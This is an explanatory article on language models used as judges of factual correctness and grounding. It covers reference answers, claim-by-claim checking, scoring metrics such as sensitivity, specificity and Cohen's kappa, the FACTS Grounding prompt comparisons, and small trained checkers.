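# Language models as judges of answer correctness, and agreement among judges as a measure of confidence

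## What does it mean for a language model to judge an answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Many people now ask LLMs factual questions, and somebody has to check the answers, often thousands at a time. Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers and developers commonly show the question and answer to another LLM and ask whether the answer is correct. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. The model that checks the answer is the judge, and its decision, "correct" or "incorrect", is the verdict.

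The meaning of "correct" depends on what the judge receives besides the question and the answer. It may get a reference answer that someone has already accepted as right, a text to check the answer against, or nothing more.

### One question, three kinds of evidence

Natural Questions, a widely used test set, includes the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?" and lists "Peking" as the answer. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives "Jicheng" as an example of a correct answer that the test set does not list.

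"Peking" is the reference answer here, meaning an answer accepted in advance as right. If the judge receives it, the judge's task is to compare the candidate answer with it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the verdict as $v = \text{LLM}(q, r, c)$, a function of the question $q$, the reference $r$ and the candidate answer $c$, so "correct" means that the candidate matches the reference. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) asks whether the two answers are equivalent in meaning with respect to the question and tells the judge, "Do not rely on external knowledge." The prompt in *SAGE* (2026) tells the judge not to solve the problem itself or argue for any other answer, though it allows a small margin of error for numbers. A judge that follows such instructions exactly has no basis for accepting "Jicheng", since the word "Peking" doesn't show that the city had another former name.

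References can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) noticed factual errors in some of the reference answers but still graded against them, so an answer that repeats one of these errors counts as correct.

Suppose instead that the judge receives a context, meaning a text that serves as evidence, such as an encyclopedia article or a page of search results. The judge then decides whether the answer is grounded, meaning that the context supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple test. A source P supports a statement s if a reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". The test applies only to full statements, so a one-word reply such as "Jicheng" first has to be expanded into "Beijing was previously known as Jicheng". The test allows some inference.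 One of the paper's examples is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month in which his first solo album appeared, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give Harrison's age, but it supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out.

With neither a reference nor a context, the judge has only its parametric knowledge, which is whatever a model can state from training alone, and "correct" means true. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 1 or 0, and counts the verdict as right if it matches the answer's actual correctness. A judge that knows some Chinese history should accept "Jicheng", but one that doesn't may reject it or accept it for no good reason. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the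 quality and variety of the references limit reference-based judging, while gaps in the model's knowledge limit judging without references.

A judge can use context to test whether an answer is true or whether the context supports it. Badshah and colleagues let an unsure judge look at web search results and judge again, to find out whether the answer is true. If the prompt instead asked whether those pages support the answer, the judge would be testing grounding. To know what a verdict means, one has to read the instructions as well as the input.

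Testing whether a judge is right about the truth also requires some record of the truth, usually a set of reference answers. In an experiment that uses them, "true" means "matches a reference that somebody checked". Even Badshah and colleagues, whose judge never sees a reference answer, score its verdicts by comparing the candidate answer with one.

### Grounded answers that are false

A prank by the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain shows that an answer can be grounded in a source and still be false. In February 2026, Germain reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT and Google now named him the greatest hot-dog eater among the world's technology journalists. Their source was an article on his own website that placed him first in an invented South Dakota contest. According to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, both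 companies' tools were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

A judge might receive the question of which technology journalist won the South Dakota contest, the answer "Thomas Germain", and that article as context. The answer is grounded in the article, so a judge instructed to check grounding should accept it, but it is false because there was no contest. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the general point that a system that answers from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) can give a wrong answer with an accurate citation if the cited document is wrong.

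An answer can also be true but not grounded, as "Jicheng" would be if the judge were given a page about Beijing that never mentions Jicheng.

This becomes a problem when someone reads a verdict of "grounded" as a verdict of "true", but it isn't a flaw in the idea of grounding. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality, and leave the quality of the source to a separate measurement. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) also separates factuality with respect to a given document from factuality about the world, and tests models on each with different questions.

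### From string matching to model grading

The traditional method of grading against a reference, exact match, does not need a language model. As Kamalloo and colleagues describe it, a program converts the candidate answer to lowercase, removes punctuation and articles, and marks the answer correct only if the result is in the list of references.

Exact matching is adequate for systems that copy a short phrase out of a passage, but language models write sentences, and their wording varies. In two examples from Kamalloo and colleagues, exact matching rejects "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the reference is "1995", and "B. R. Ambedkar" when the reference is "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Wang and colleagues apply a looser rule to long replies, accepting any reply that contains the reference. This rule accepts the Jordan sentence, but it would also accept "it was never called Peking"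 when the reference is "Peking".

Partial credit for shared words does not help much either. The usual word-overlap score, F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. Suppose the reference is "the money supply will increase". Ignoring "the", the answer "the money supply will decrease" shares three of its four words and scores 2 × 3 / 8 = 0.75. This contradiction scores higher than "more money circulates", a fair paraphrase that shares only one word and scores 2 × 1 / 7, or about 0.29. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same weakness, that a wrong answer may share nearly all of the reference's wording and a right one may share little.

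*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave model grading its name and was the first systematic study of it. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. It described three forms of model grading: choosing the better of two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading with a reference solution in view. The study measured which chatbot replies people prefer, not which are factually correct. A month earlier, in May 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues had used a model to judge factual correctness. They gave it a question, the reference answer "Peking" and the candidate answer "Jicheng", followed by "Is candidate correct?" They hoped the model would use its own knowledge to connect the two names. Some later prompts tell the judge not to use such knowledge.

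A yes-or-no verdict is still crude. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight classes. An answer may repeat the reference exactly, reword it, or be different but equally good (two people asked to name three European cities can both be right without naming any of the same ones). It may be right with accurate extra detail, only partly complete, or right with a false claim attached. The remaining classes are contradictions and other plain mistakes. A judge with two verdicts has to divide these classes into correct and incorrect, and careful graders could disagree about where to put incomplete answers and right answers that include a false claim.

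One way around the difficulty is to write questions that have a single indisputable answer, as Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They also added a third grade, "not attempted", for replies that do not commit to an answer. Cheng and colleagues added a fourth, "unknown", for when the grader cannot tell whether the reply and the reference agree. They also included tolerances in some references. For the boiling point of triphosgene, the reference answer is 206 °C, and anything from 203 to 206 °C is acceptable.

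### Scoring the judge

Measuring how good a judge is requires answers whose correctness is already known, usually from human graders. Each answer is either correct or incorrect, and the judge can call it either one, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Answer is in fact correct | Answer is in fact incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | right acceptance (*a*) | wrong acceptance (*b*) |
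| **Judge rejects** | wrong rejection (*c*) | right rejection (*d*) |

Each letter is the number of answers in its cell. Raw accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, $(a+d)/(a+b+c+d)$. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $a/(a+c)$. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects, $d/(b+d)$.

Raw accuracy is the most natural of these measures and the most likely to mislead. Suppose 85 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts all 100 without checking them. Its raw accuracy is 85% and its sensitivity is 100%. Its specificity is zero because it catches none of the 15 wrong answers, and catching wrong answers is presumably the reason to use a judge.

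A second judge, which evaluates each answer, accepts 72 of the 85 correct answers and rejects 12 of the 15 incorrect ones. It gives 84 right verdicts, one fewer than the judge that accepts everything.

Two other common measures do expose the difference. Macro-F1 uses the F1 formula again, on answers this time and not on words. One computes it once for the class "correct", $2a/(2a+b+c)$, and once for the class "incorrect", $2d/(2d+b+c)$, and takes the plain average, so that the 15 wrong answers weigh as much as the 85 right ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. Call the raw accuracy $p_o$, and let $p_e$ stand for the accuracy one would expect if the judge gave out the same number of acceptances at random. Kappa divides the judge's gain over chance by the largest gain possible:

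$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels, and 0 is no better than chance.

| | Accepts everything | Does some work |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | 85, 15, 0, 0 | 72, 3, 13, 12 |
| Raw accuracy | 85% | 84% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 84.7% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 |

(For the working judge, $p_e$ is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.675, which gives a kappa of 0.165 / 0.325.)

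Most of these numbers change when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, even if the judge stays the same. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, the judge that accepts everything drops to 50% accuracy, while the working judge gets about 82% and its kappa rises from 0.51 to about 0.65. Sensitivity and specificity do not change, provided the new answers are no harder to judge than the old ones, so they are the most useful pair of figures to have. Raw accuracy is hard to interpret without the share of answers that are correct.

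### Panels and confidence

All of these measures describe a judge's performance over many answers, but they do not show which individual verdicts to trust. A common way to estimate how far to trust a verdict is to collect several on the same answer, from different models or from repeated runs of one model, and check whether they agree.

A group of judges is called a panel. Its simplest joint decision is the majority verdict, and the vote share is the fraction of judges that gave that verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) calls this fraction vote agreement. If four out of five judges accept the answer "Jicheng", the majority verdict is "correct" and the vote share is 0.8.

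A vote share of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the verdict is right only if the vote share is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often verdicts with that share are right. About 80% of all verdicts with a vote share of 0.8 would then be right.

A score can also be useful just for separating right verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong verdict as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a panel's unanimous verdicts are right 75% of the time and its four-to-one verdicts are right 60% of the time, the panel is overconfident at both levels, but it still correctly ranks the four-to-one verdicts as riskier.

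Finally, a system can abstain when its uncertainty is above some threshold, to lower the error rate among the verdicts it gives. Coverage is the share of items on which it gives a verdict. A system that withholds the most uncertain half of its verdicts has a coverage of 0.5.

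## How does a judge check an answer against a supplied context?

A language model can add details that are not in the document it was given. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did this in 6.5 to 19.2% of their summaries on a leaderboard run by the company Vectara in October 2026. A judge that receives the same document can look for these additions, most thoroughly by checking the answer piece by piece.

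### From claims to a verdict

The judge, or a separate model, first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. The judge then looks for the passage in the context that is relevant to each claim. It labels the claim supported, contradicted, or, if the context neither supports nor contradicts it, unsupported. A fixed rule combines the labels into one verdict.

Suppose the context is a short notice: "The Harbour Museum is open from 10 am to 5 pm, Tuesday to Sunday. Children under 12 enter free. There is a café on the ground floor." A visitor asks whether a nine-year-old can come on Saturday and whether there is anywhere to eat. The answer is: "Yes, the museum is open on Saturday from 10 am to 5 pm, and your nine-year-old gets in free. The café on the ground floor serves hot lunches until 3 pm. Enjoy your visit!"

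| Claim | Passage in the notice | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The museum is open on Saturday from 10 am to 5 pm | "open from 10 am to 5 pm, Tuesday to Sunday" | supported |
| A nine-year-old gets in free | "Children under 12 enter free" | supported |
| There is a café on the ground floor | "There is a café on the ground floor" | supported |
| The café serves hot lunches until 3 pm | none | unsupported |
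| "Enjoy your visit!" | none needed | nothing to check |

The notice supports three of the four claims, and most people would call the answer helpful. Under the usual rule, however, one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so the verdict is "not grounded". The unsupported claim, that the café serves lunch until 3 pm, may well be true, but the notice doesn't include it. If the answer had put the café on the second floor, that claim would be labeled "contradicted" and the verdict would be the same.

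Some systems use softer rules. RAGAS, a popular open-source tool, reports the share of claims that the context supports, which is 0.75 for the museum answer. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the claims' scores for a long response and passes the response if the result is above 0.5. If the three supported claims score 0.95 each and the claim about lunches scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is about 0.17, so the museum answer still fails. A plain average would be about 0.73, and the answer would pass.

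The strict rule is easy to write down. *MiniCheck* (2024) defines a function $M(D, c)$ that returns 1 if document $D$ supports claim $c$ and 0 if it does not. When there are several documents, one that supports the claim is enough. If every claim has to pass, the verdict is

$$V = \min_i \max_j M(D_j, c_i).$$

A claim that needs one fact from each of two documents fails under this formula, unless the judge reads the two documents together.

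Splitting an answer into claims can be difficult because a single sentence may contain several. In one example from *MiniCheck*, a sentence says that some airlines argue they can control neither the weather nor labor problems, and that experts disagree. It contains four claims, two about what airlines argue and two about what experts dispute. In the interview that the sentence summarizes, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labor. The interview therefore supports three of the claims but not the fourth, that experts disagree about the weather. A reader who checks the sentence as a whole could easily miss the unsupported claim.

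The pieces also have to make sense on their own. A judge can't check "He moved there in 1990" without knowing who moved and where. Language models seem to be good at writing self-contained pieces. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misreported the response, and 13 (3.2%) were hard to interpret without the surrounding text.

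A bigger problem with the strict rule is that small errors add up. *MiniCheck* mentions biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Suppose a judge accepts a supported claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A fully grounded response with 30 claims then passes with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. To pass nine in ten such responses, the judge would have to be right on about 99.65% of the supported claims. Errors on one text are probably not independent, so the real pass rate should be higher than 21%, but still lower than the judge's accuracy on single claims. These errors also make the judge look better at catching bad responses than it is, since it rejects some of them because of a supported claim.

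### How much the prompt matters

The alternative is to show the judge the whole response and ask for a single verdict. This takes less computation, but *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that correct text around an isolated error can hide it. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of both approaches in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*.

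The FACTS Grounding leaderboard, which Jacovi and colleagues described in January 2025, ranks language models by how well they keep to a supplied document. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a request written by a person, a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and an instruction to use only that document. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses. A response passed only if the document supported every claim that needed support. Each judge's score for a model was the share of the model's responses that it passed, and the leaderboard averaged the three scores. The team used several judges because models tend to favor their own outputs.

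Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates on about 400 human-labeled responses to choose one for each judge. The published error rates are consistent with 344 grounded responses and 62 ungrounded ones. Sensitivity here is the share of grounded responses that the judge labeled grounded, and specificity is the share of ungrounded responses that it labeled ungrounded. GPT-4o's results were as follows.

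| Template | What GPT-4o had to do | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | use a template named after a test of short factual answers | 99% | 2% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Response-level | give one verdict on the whole response | 99% | 6% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Implicit span-level | label each sentence, then give an overall verdict | 97% | 13% | 84% | 0.55 |
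| Span-level | judge one piece of the response per prompt | 90% | 35% | 82% | 0.63 |
| JSON (alt) | label each sentence and quote the relevant passage | 88% | 47% | 82% | 0.67 |
| JSON | the same, with orders to be very strict | 83% | 68% | 81% | 0.70 |
| JSON with double-check | the same, then check each sentence against its quotation | 61% | 82% | 64% | 0.58 |

With the SimpleQA template, GPT-4o passed 98% of the ungrounded responses (61 of 62). With the JSON template, it passed 32%. (JSON is a structured text format that programs can read.) The model and the responses were the same, so the difference comes from the prompt. Raw accuracy does not reveal this difference, since the nearly useless SimpleQA judge is three points more accurate than the JSON judge.

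The response-level and span-level templates give the fairest comparison of whole-response and piece-by-piece checking, because their wording is nearly identical. Checking in pieces raised specificity from 6 to 35% for GPT-4o, from 5 to 21% for Gemini and from 27 to 79% for Claude. All three judges also rejected more grounded responses, as one would expect if small errors add up, with Claude's sensitivity falling from 93 to 78%.

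Stricter instructions also raised specificity, by 13 points for Claude and Gemini and 21 points for GPT-4o. Unlike the JSON (alt) template, the stricter JSON template requires a supporting quotation to fully establish the sentence, and counts a sentence as unsupported if it lacks indisputable evidence. It also forbids outside knowledge unless the knowledge is trivial, although judges do not always obey this rule when they believe the text is wrong.

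No template was best for every judge. JSON gave the highest macro-F1 for GPT-4o and Gemini, but Claude rejected 35% of the grounded responses with JSON and did best with the implicit span-level template. With only 62 ungrounded responses, a specificity of 68% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so the order of the better templates could easily change on new data. The team also picked the best of seven templates using the same responses it scored them on, which slightly overstates the winners' performance, but neither problem could explain a gap of 66 points.

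Splitting sentences further seems to help much less. *MiniCheck* splits single sentences into their individual facts, typically two to four per sentence. This raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points and doubled the cost of running it. The scores of seven smaller checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. This is consistent with the FACTS result, because an error in one sentence has far less text around it than an error in a page.

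In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared judging separately extracted claims with judging whole summaries on four datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The small model Llama 3.1 8B did better with extraction, scoring 68% on claims and at most 59% on whole summaries. GPT-4o did worse with it, scoring 73% on claims and 77% on whole summaries. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not be the only reason for these gaps. One of the whole-summary prompts, the FACTS JSON template, already makes the judge go through the sentences. A strong model can probably do the splitting itself if the prompt tells it to.

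### Choosing a judge when most answers are good

For the second version, in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts for the models under test but replaced the judges with newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the judging prompt. They chose this combination by macro-F1 on 320 responses with human labels. Both judges scored about 0.65.

The results do not include specificity, but it can be calculated from the reported accuracy, recall and precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 75.94%, so it was wrong on 77 of the 320 responses. Its recall (also called sensitivity) was 83.33%, and its precision, the share of its acceptances that were right, was 85.71%. If $G$ is the number of grounded responses, the judge wrongly rejected $0.1667G$ and correctly accepted $0.8333G$. It made one wrong acceptance for every six correct ones, which adds $0.1389G$ errors. The total,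 $0.3056G$, must equal 77, so $G$ is 252 and the other 68 responses were ungrounded. The judge accepted 35 of those 68 and rejected 33, a specificity of about 49%. The same calculation gives about 68% for GPT-5.

| | Accepts everything | Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | GPT-5, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded responses accepted (of 252) | 252 | 249 | 210 | 183 |
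| Ungrounded responses rejected (of 68) | 0 | 10 | 33 | 46 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 72.6% |
| Specificity | 0% | 14.7% | 48.5% | 67.6% |
| Raw accuracy | 78.8% | 80.9% | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Both of the chosen judges are less accurate than a rule that accepts every response, which would be right 78.8% of the time. The most accurate judge in the comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the old prompt, was right 80.9% of the time but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. A leaderboard for grounding needs a judge that can find ungrounded responses, because a judge that passes nearly everything gives every model nearly the same score.

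Macro-F1 penalizes this kind of leniency because it weights both classes equally. A judge that accepts every answer scores 0.88 on the grounded class and 0 on the ungrounded class, which averages to 0.44. Balanced accuracy would have led to the same two judges, with 70% for GPT-5 and 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice was therefore reasonable, although Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt had a macro-F1 only half a point lower.

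Individual verdicts can still be unreliable. GPT-5 rejected 115 responses and was right about 46 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75 and was right about 33, so more than half of each judge's rejections were wrong. Anyone who used these judges to block answers, rather than to rank models, would block more good answers than bad ones.

The prompt still mattered for newer models. With the old prompt, GPT-5 caught 19 of the 68 ungrounded responses and accepted 93% of the grounded ones. With a revision that Cheng and colleagues describe as slight, it caught 46 and accepted 73%.

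### Grounded answers that avoid the question

A model can get a perfect grounding score by saying almost nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this reply, but it doesn't answer the user's question.

FACTS therefore has a separate eligibility check. The judges receive the user's request, the response and a baseline response for comparison, list the instructions in the request, and decide whether the response follows them. In the first version, a response was ineligible only if all three judges found major problems with it. Ineligible responses counted as failures even if they were fully grounded in the context. This lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place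 to second.

The eligibility check was lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 labeled responses, and their error rates seem to make sense only if ineligible responses are the positive class. On that reading, Claude caught 37% of the ineligible responses, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 19%. Since all three had to agree that a response was ineligible, the check could catch no more than about one in five. The team accepted this because it wanted to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on grounding.

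When a document lacks the requested information, a good response says so and stops. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) ran RAGAS on 20 responses to questions that the context only partly covered. RAGAS gave none of them full marks, not even the five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that such a score is a poor guide when a response should hold back. A judge built for the study agreed with the author on 19 of the 20 responses.

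ContextualJudgeBench (2025) tests judges on several of these qualities. According to *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), it contains 2,000 pairs of responses that differ in whether they rightly refuse to answer, keep to the context, cover what the user asked or stay concise. The judge picks the better response in each pair, so the benchmark measures preferences between answers, not verdicts on single ones.

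### Harder cases and longer documents

Some tests focus on cases that are difficult for judges. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries by ten models from eight families, and human annotators marked the exact words that the source did not support. Automatic detectors were only about 50% accurate. *FaithBench* picked articles on which detectors disagreed, so the figure is a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary summaries.

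FaithBench also labels an unsupported detail "benign" if it is true but missing from the article, and "unwanted" if it contradicts the article or has no support anywhere. Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and unclear cases and tested newer judges on the rest. Among judges given no examples to learn from, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with a balanced accuracy of 69%.

FaithJudge also gives o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article, along with human annotations of those summaries. Balanced accuracy rose to 84%. The judge caught 322 of 396 unwanted cases and accepted 176 of 203 clean summaries. The method is useful for comparing many models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't help with a new document, because nobody has annotated summaries of it yet.

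General examples also help. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) tested 12 language models with and without nine worked examples in the prompt. The examples improved all the models except one, and OpenAI's o1 with examples did best overall.

Long documents make the task harder. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers with contexts of up to 94,000 characters. Their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found ungrounded answers with an F1 score of 0.69 overall, 0.71 on contexts shorter than 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those longer than 5,000. The other five detectors' scores fell further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may handle long contexts better.

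### Small checkers trained for the task

Checking every claim in every answer with a large model is expensive, so several groups have trained small models just for this task. One of them, MiniCheck, has 770 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards.

Such a checker has to learn from documents that almost support a claim, and these are rare. *MiniCheck* created them artificially. GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact, so that the fact followed only from both sentences together. GPT-4 then turned all the sentences into a document that supported the claim, and wrote other versions that each left out one sentence and usually no longer supported it. To tell these documents apart, the checker had to check every fact and combine information from different sentences.

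The team trained MiniCheck on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset, then tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labeled claims from ten earlier datasets. MiniCheck scored 74.7% balanced accuracy, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

Training can also put a small model ahead of a larger one. *SIRIN* (2026) tested detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and descriptions with labeled hallucinations. Across the three tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B detected responses with hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.79 before training and 0.92 to 0.94 after. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, without this training, scored 0.82 to 0.89. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports an average macro-F1 of 0.84 on six datasets for a trained model with 8 billion parameters.

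Results like these depend on the kind of errors in the test, and errors that a model produces on request are apparently easy to recognize. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had an F1 score of 0.996 on a dataset whose hallucinations another model had produced on request. Models trained in the same way scored about 0.67 on two datasets with errors that arose naturally.

LLM-AggreFact now has eleven datasets and 29,320 test claims. In November 2026, the top five places on its leaderboard belonged to "decision models", which return a probability for a closed question and do not write text. The best of these had a balanced accuracy of 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines three models, scored 79.51%, a statistical tie. The leading score has risen by only about four points since GPT-4's result in 2024, though the extra dataset makes the comparison inexact.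 The leading systems score about 90% on one dataset and about 60% on another.

Hobbs and Hinson also measured each of two current decision models on its own. Each model accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones, so about a third of the unsupported claims got through.

### Errors in the human labels

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes come from mislabeled or ambiguous examples. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and had four language models check them. When a model disagreed with the human label and three further judges found its reasoning sound, people reviewed the example again. Of the 344 examples they reviewed, they found that 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, which together make up about 16% of the collection.

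In one ambiguous example, the claim says "Red Devils" where the document says "United". The Red Devils are Manchester United, so somebody who follows football would accept the claim, but others might not. After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine checkers. It did particularly badly on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

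People also find the task hard. In Chen and colleagues' study, a single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined the cases where a model and the original label disagreed, and they agreed with each other on 83 to 87% of them. Differences of a point or two between judges, like those at the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, could easily come from errors in the labels.

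## How well can a judge check answers from its own knowledge, and what does retrieval add?

Often a judge has no reference answer or document to check against, as when someone asks a chatbot an ordinary question and wants to know whether the reply is true. The judge then has to rely on what it learned in training or look for evidence, usually on the web.

### Judging from memory

For the first case, Badshah and colleagues use a short prompt that gives the judge a question and a candidate answer, and tells it to decide "using your own knowledge" and reply True or False with a brief explanation. To decide well, the judge has to recall an answer, or work one out from related facts, and compare it with the candidate, but it doesn't have to write out any of these steps. In this prompt the decision comes before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced it. Other prompts let the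 judge reason in writing first.

A judge that relies on its own knowledge can fail in two ways. It may never have learned the fact, which is likely for recent events, obscure people and specialist subjects, or it may confidently recall something false. In one of Badshah and colleagues' examples, the question is who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in SpongeBob SquarePants (Johnny Depp). Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered "Steve Carell". The judge, the larger Qwen3-14B, accepted this and added, "This is a well-documented fact." It also wrongly accepted that Chad has a plain green flag and that "The Great American Chocolate Bar" is a Milky Way (it is a Hershey bar).

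When a judge falsely recalls a fact in this way, it does not show the uncertainty it might show if it lacked the knowledge. A system that searches the web only when its judge is unsure will therefore accept these verdicts without a search.

In all three examples, the answer and the verdict came from models of the same family. Two models that learned from similar text can easily make the same wrong association, so the judge may accept a wrong answer because it matches its own. The risk is presumably greatest when a model judges its own answers.

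### Questions that the judge cannot answer

*JudgeBench* (2024) assumes that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the test set used by Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people graded each of the 1,200 responses three times. A response with any wrong part counted as wrong. The team left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

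Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judge's verdict was the majority of five runs. The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the team knew which ones each judge could answer correctly. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human graders, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa).

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, human reference |
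|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. With one, they did well on the same questions, so they could compare two answers but had lacked a correct one to compare against.

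Kappa also depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, which probably differs between the questions a judge can answer and those it can't. This may be why GPT-4o with a reference seems to do better on the questions it couldn't answer. It is safer to compare judging with and without a reference, since both use the same questions and responses.

Asking the judge to write its own reference first does not help. On the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa was 0.13 with its own reference and 0.16 with none. In a second task, where the judge had to pick the correct one of two responses, its own reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. Judges also accepted wrong responses more often when they had written them, especially if they had no reference or used one they had written themselves.

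A reference only helps if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with references written by people, 0.61 with human-checked answers from GPT-4o, 0.50 with a reference answer to an unrelated question, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. A slightly wrong reference is therefore much worse than none, and such references are not rare. The team checked the 40 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. A model can apparently write the references, but someone has to check them.

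These judges all date from 2024. Newer models can answer many more questions, so fewer of their verdicts should fall in the part of the table where judges do badly, but people also want judges for harder questions than before. Few studies directly test how well the strongest models of 2026 judge factual answers without references, and the nearest evidence suggests that judges are still too lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) bases the claim in its title on experiments in three languages.

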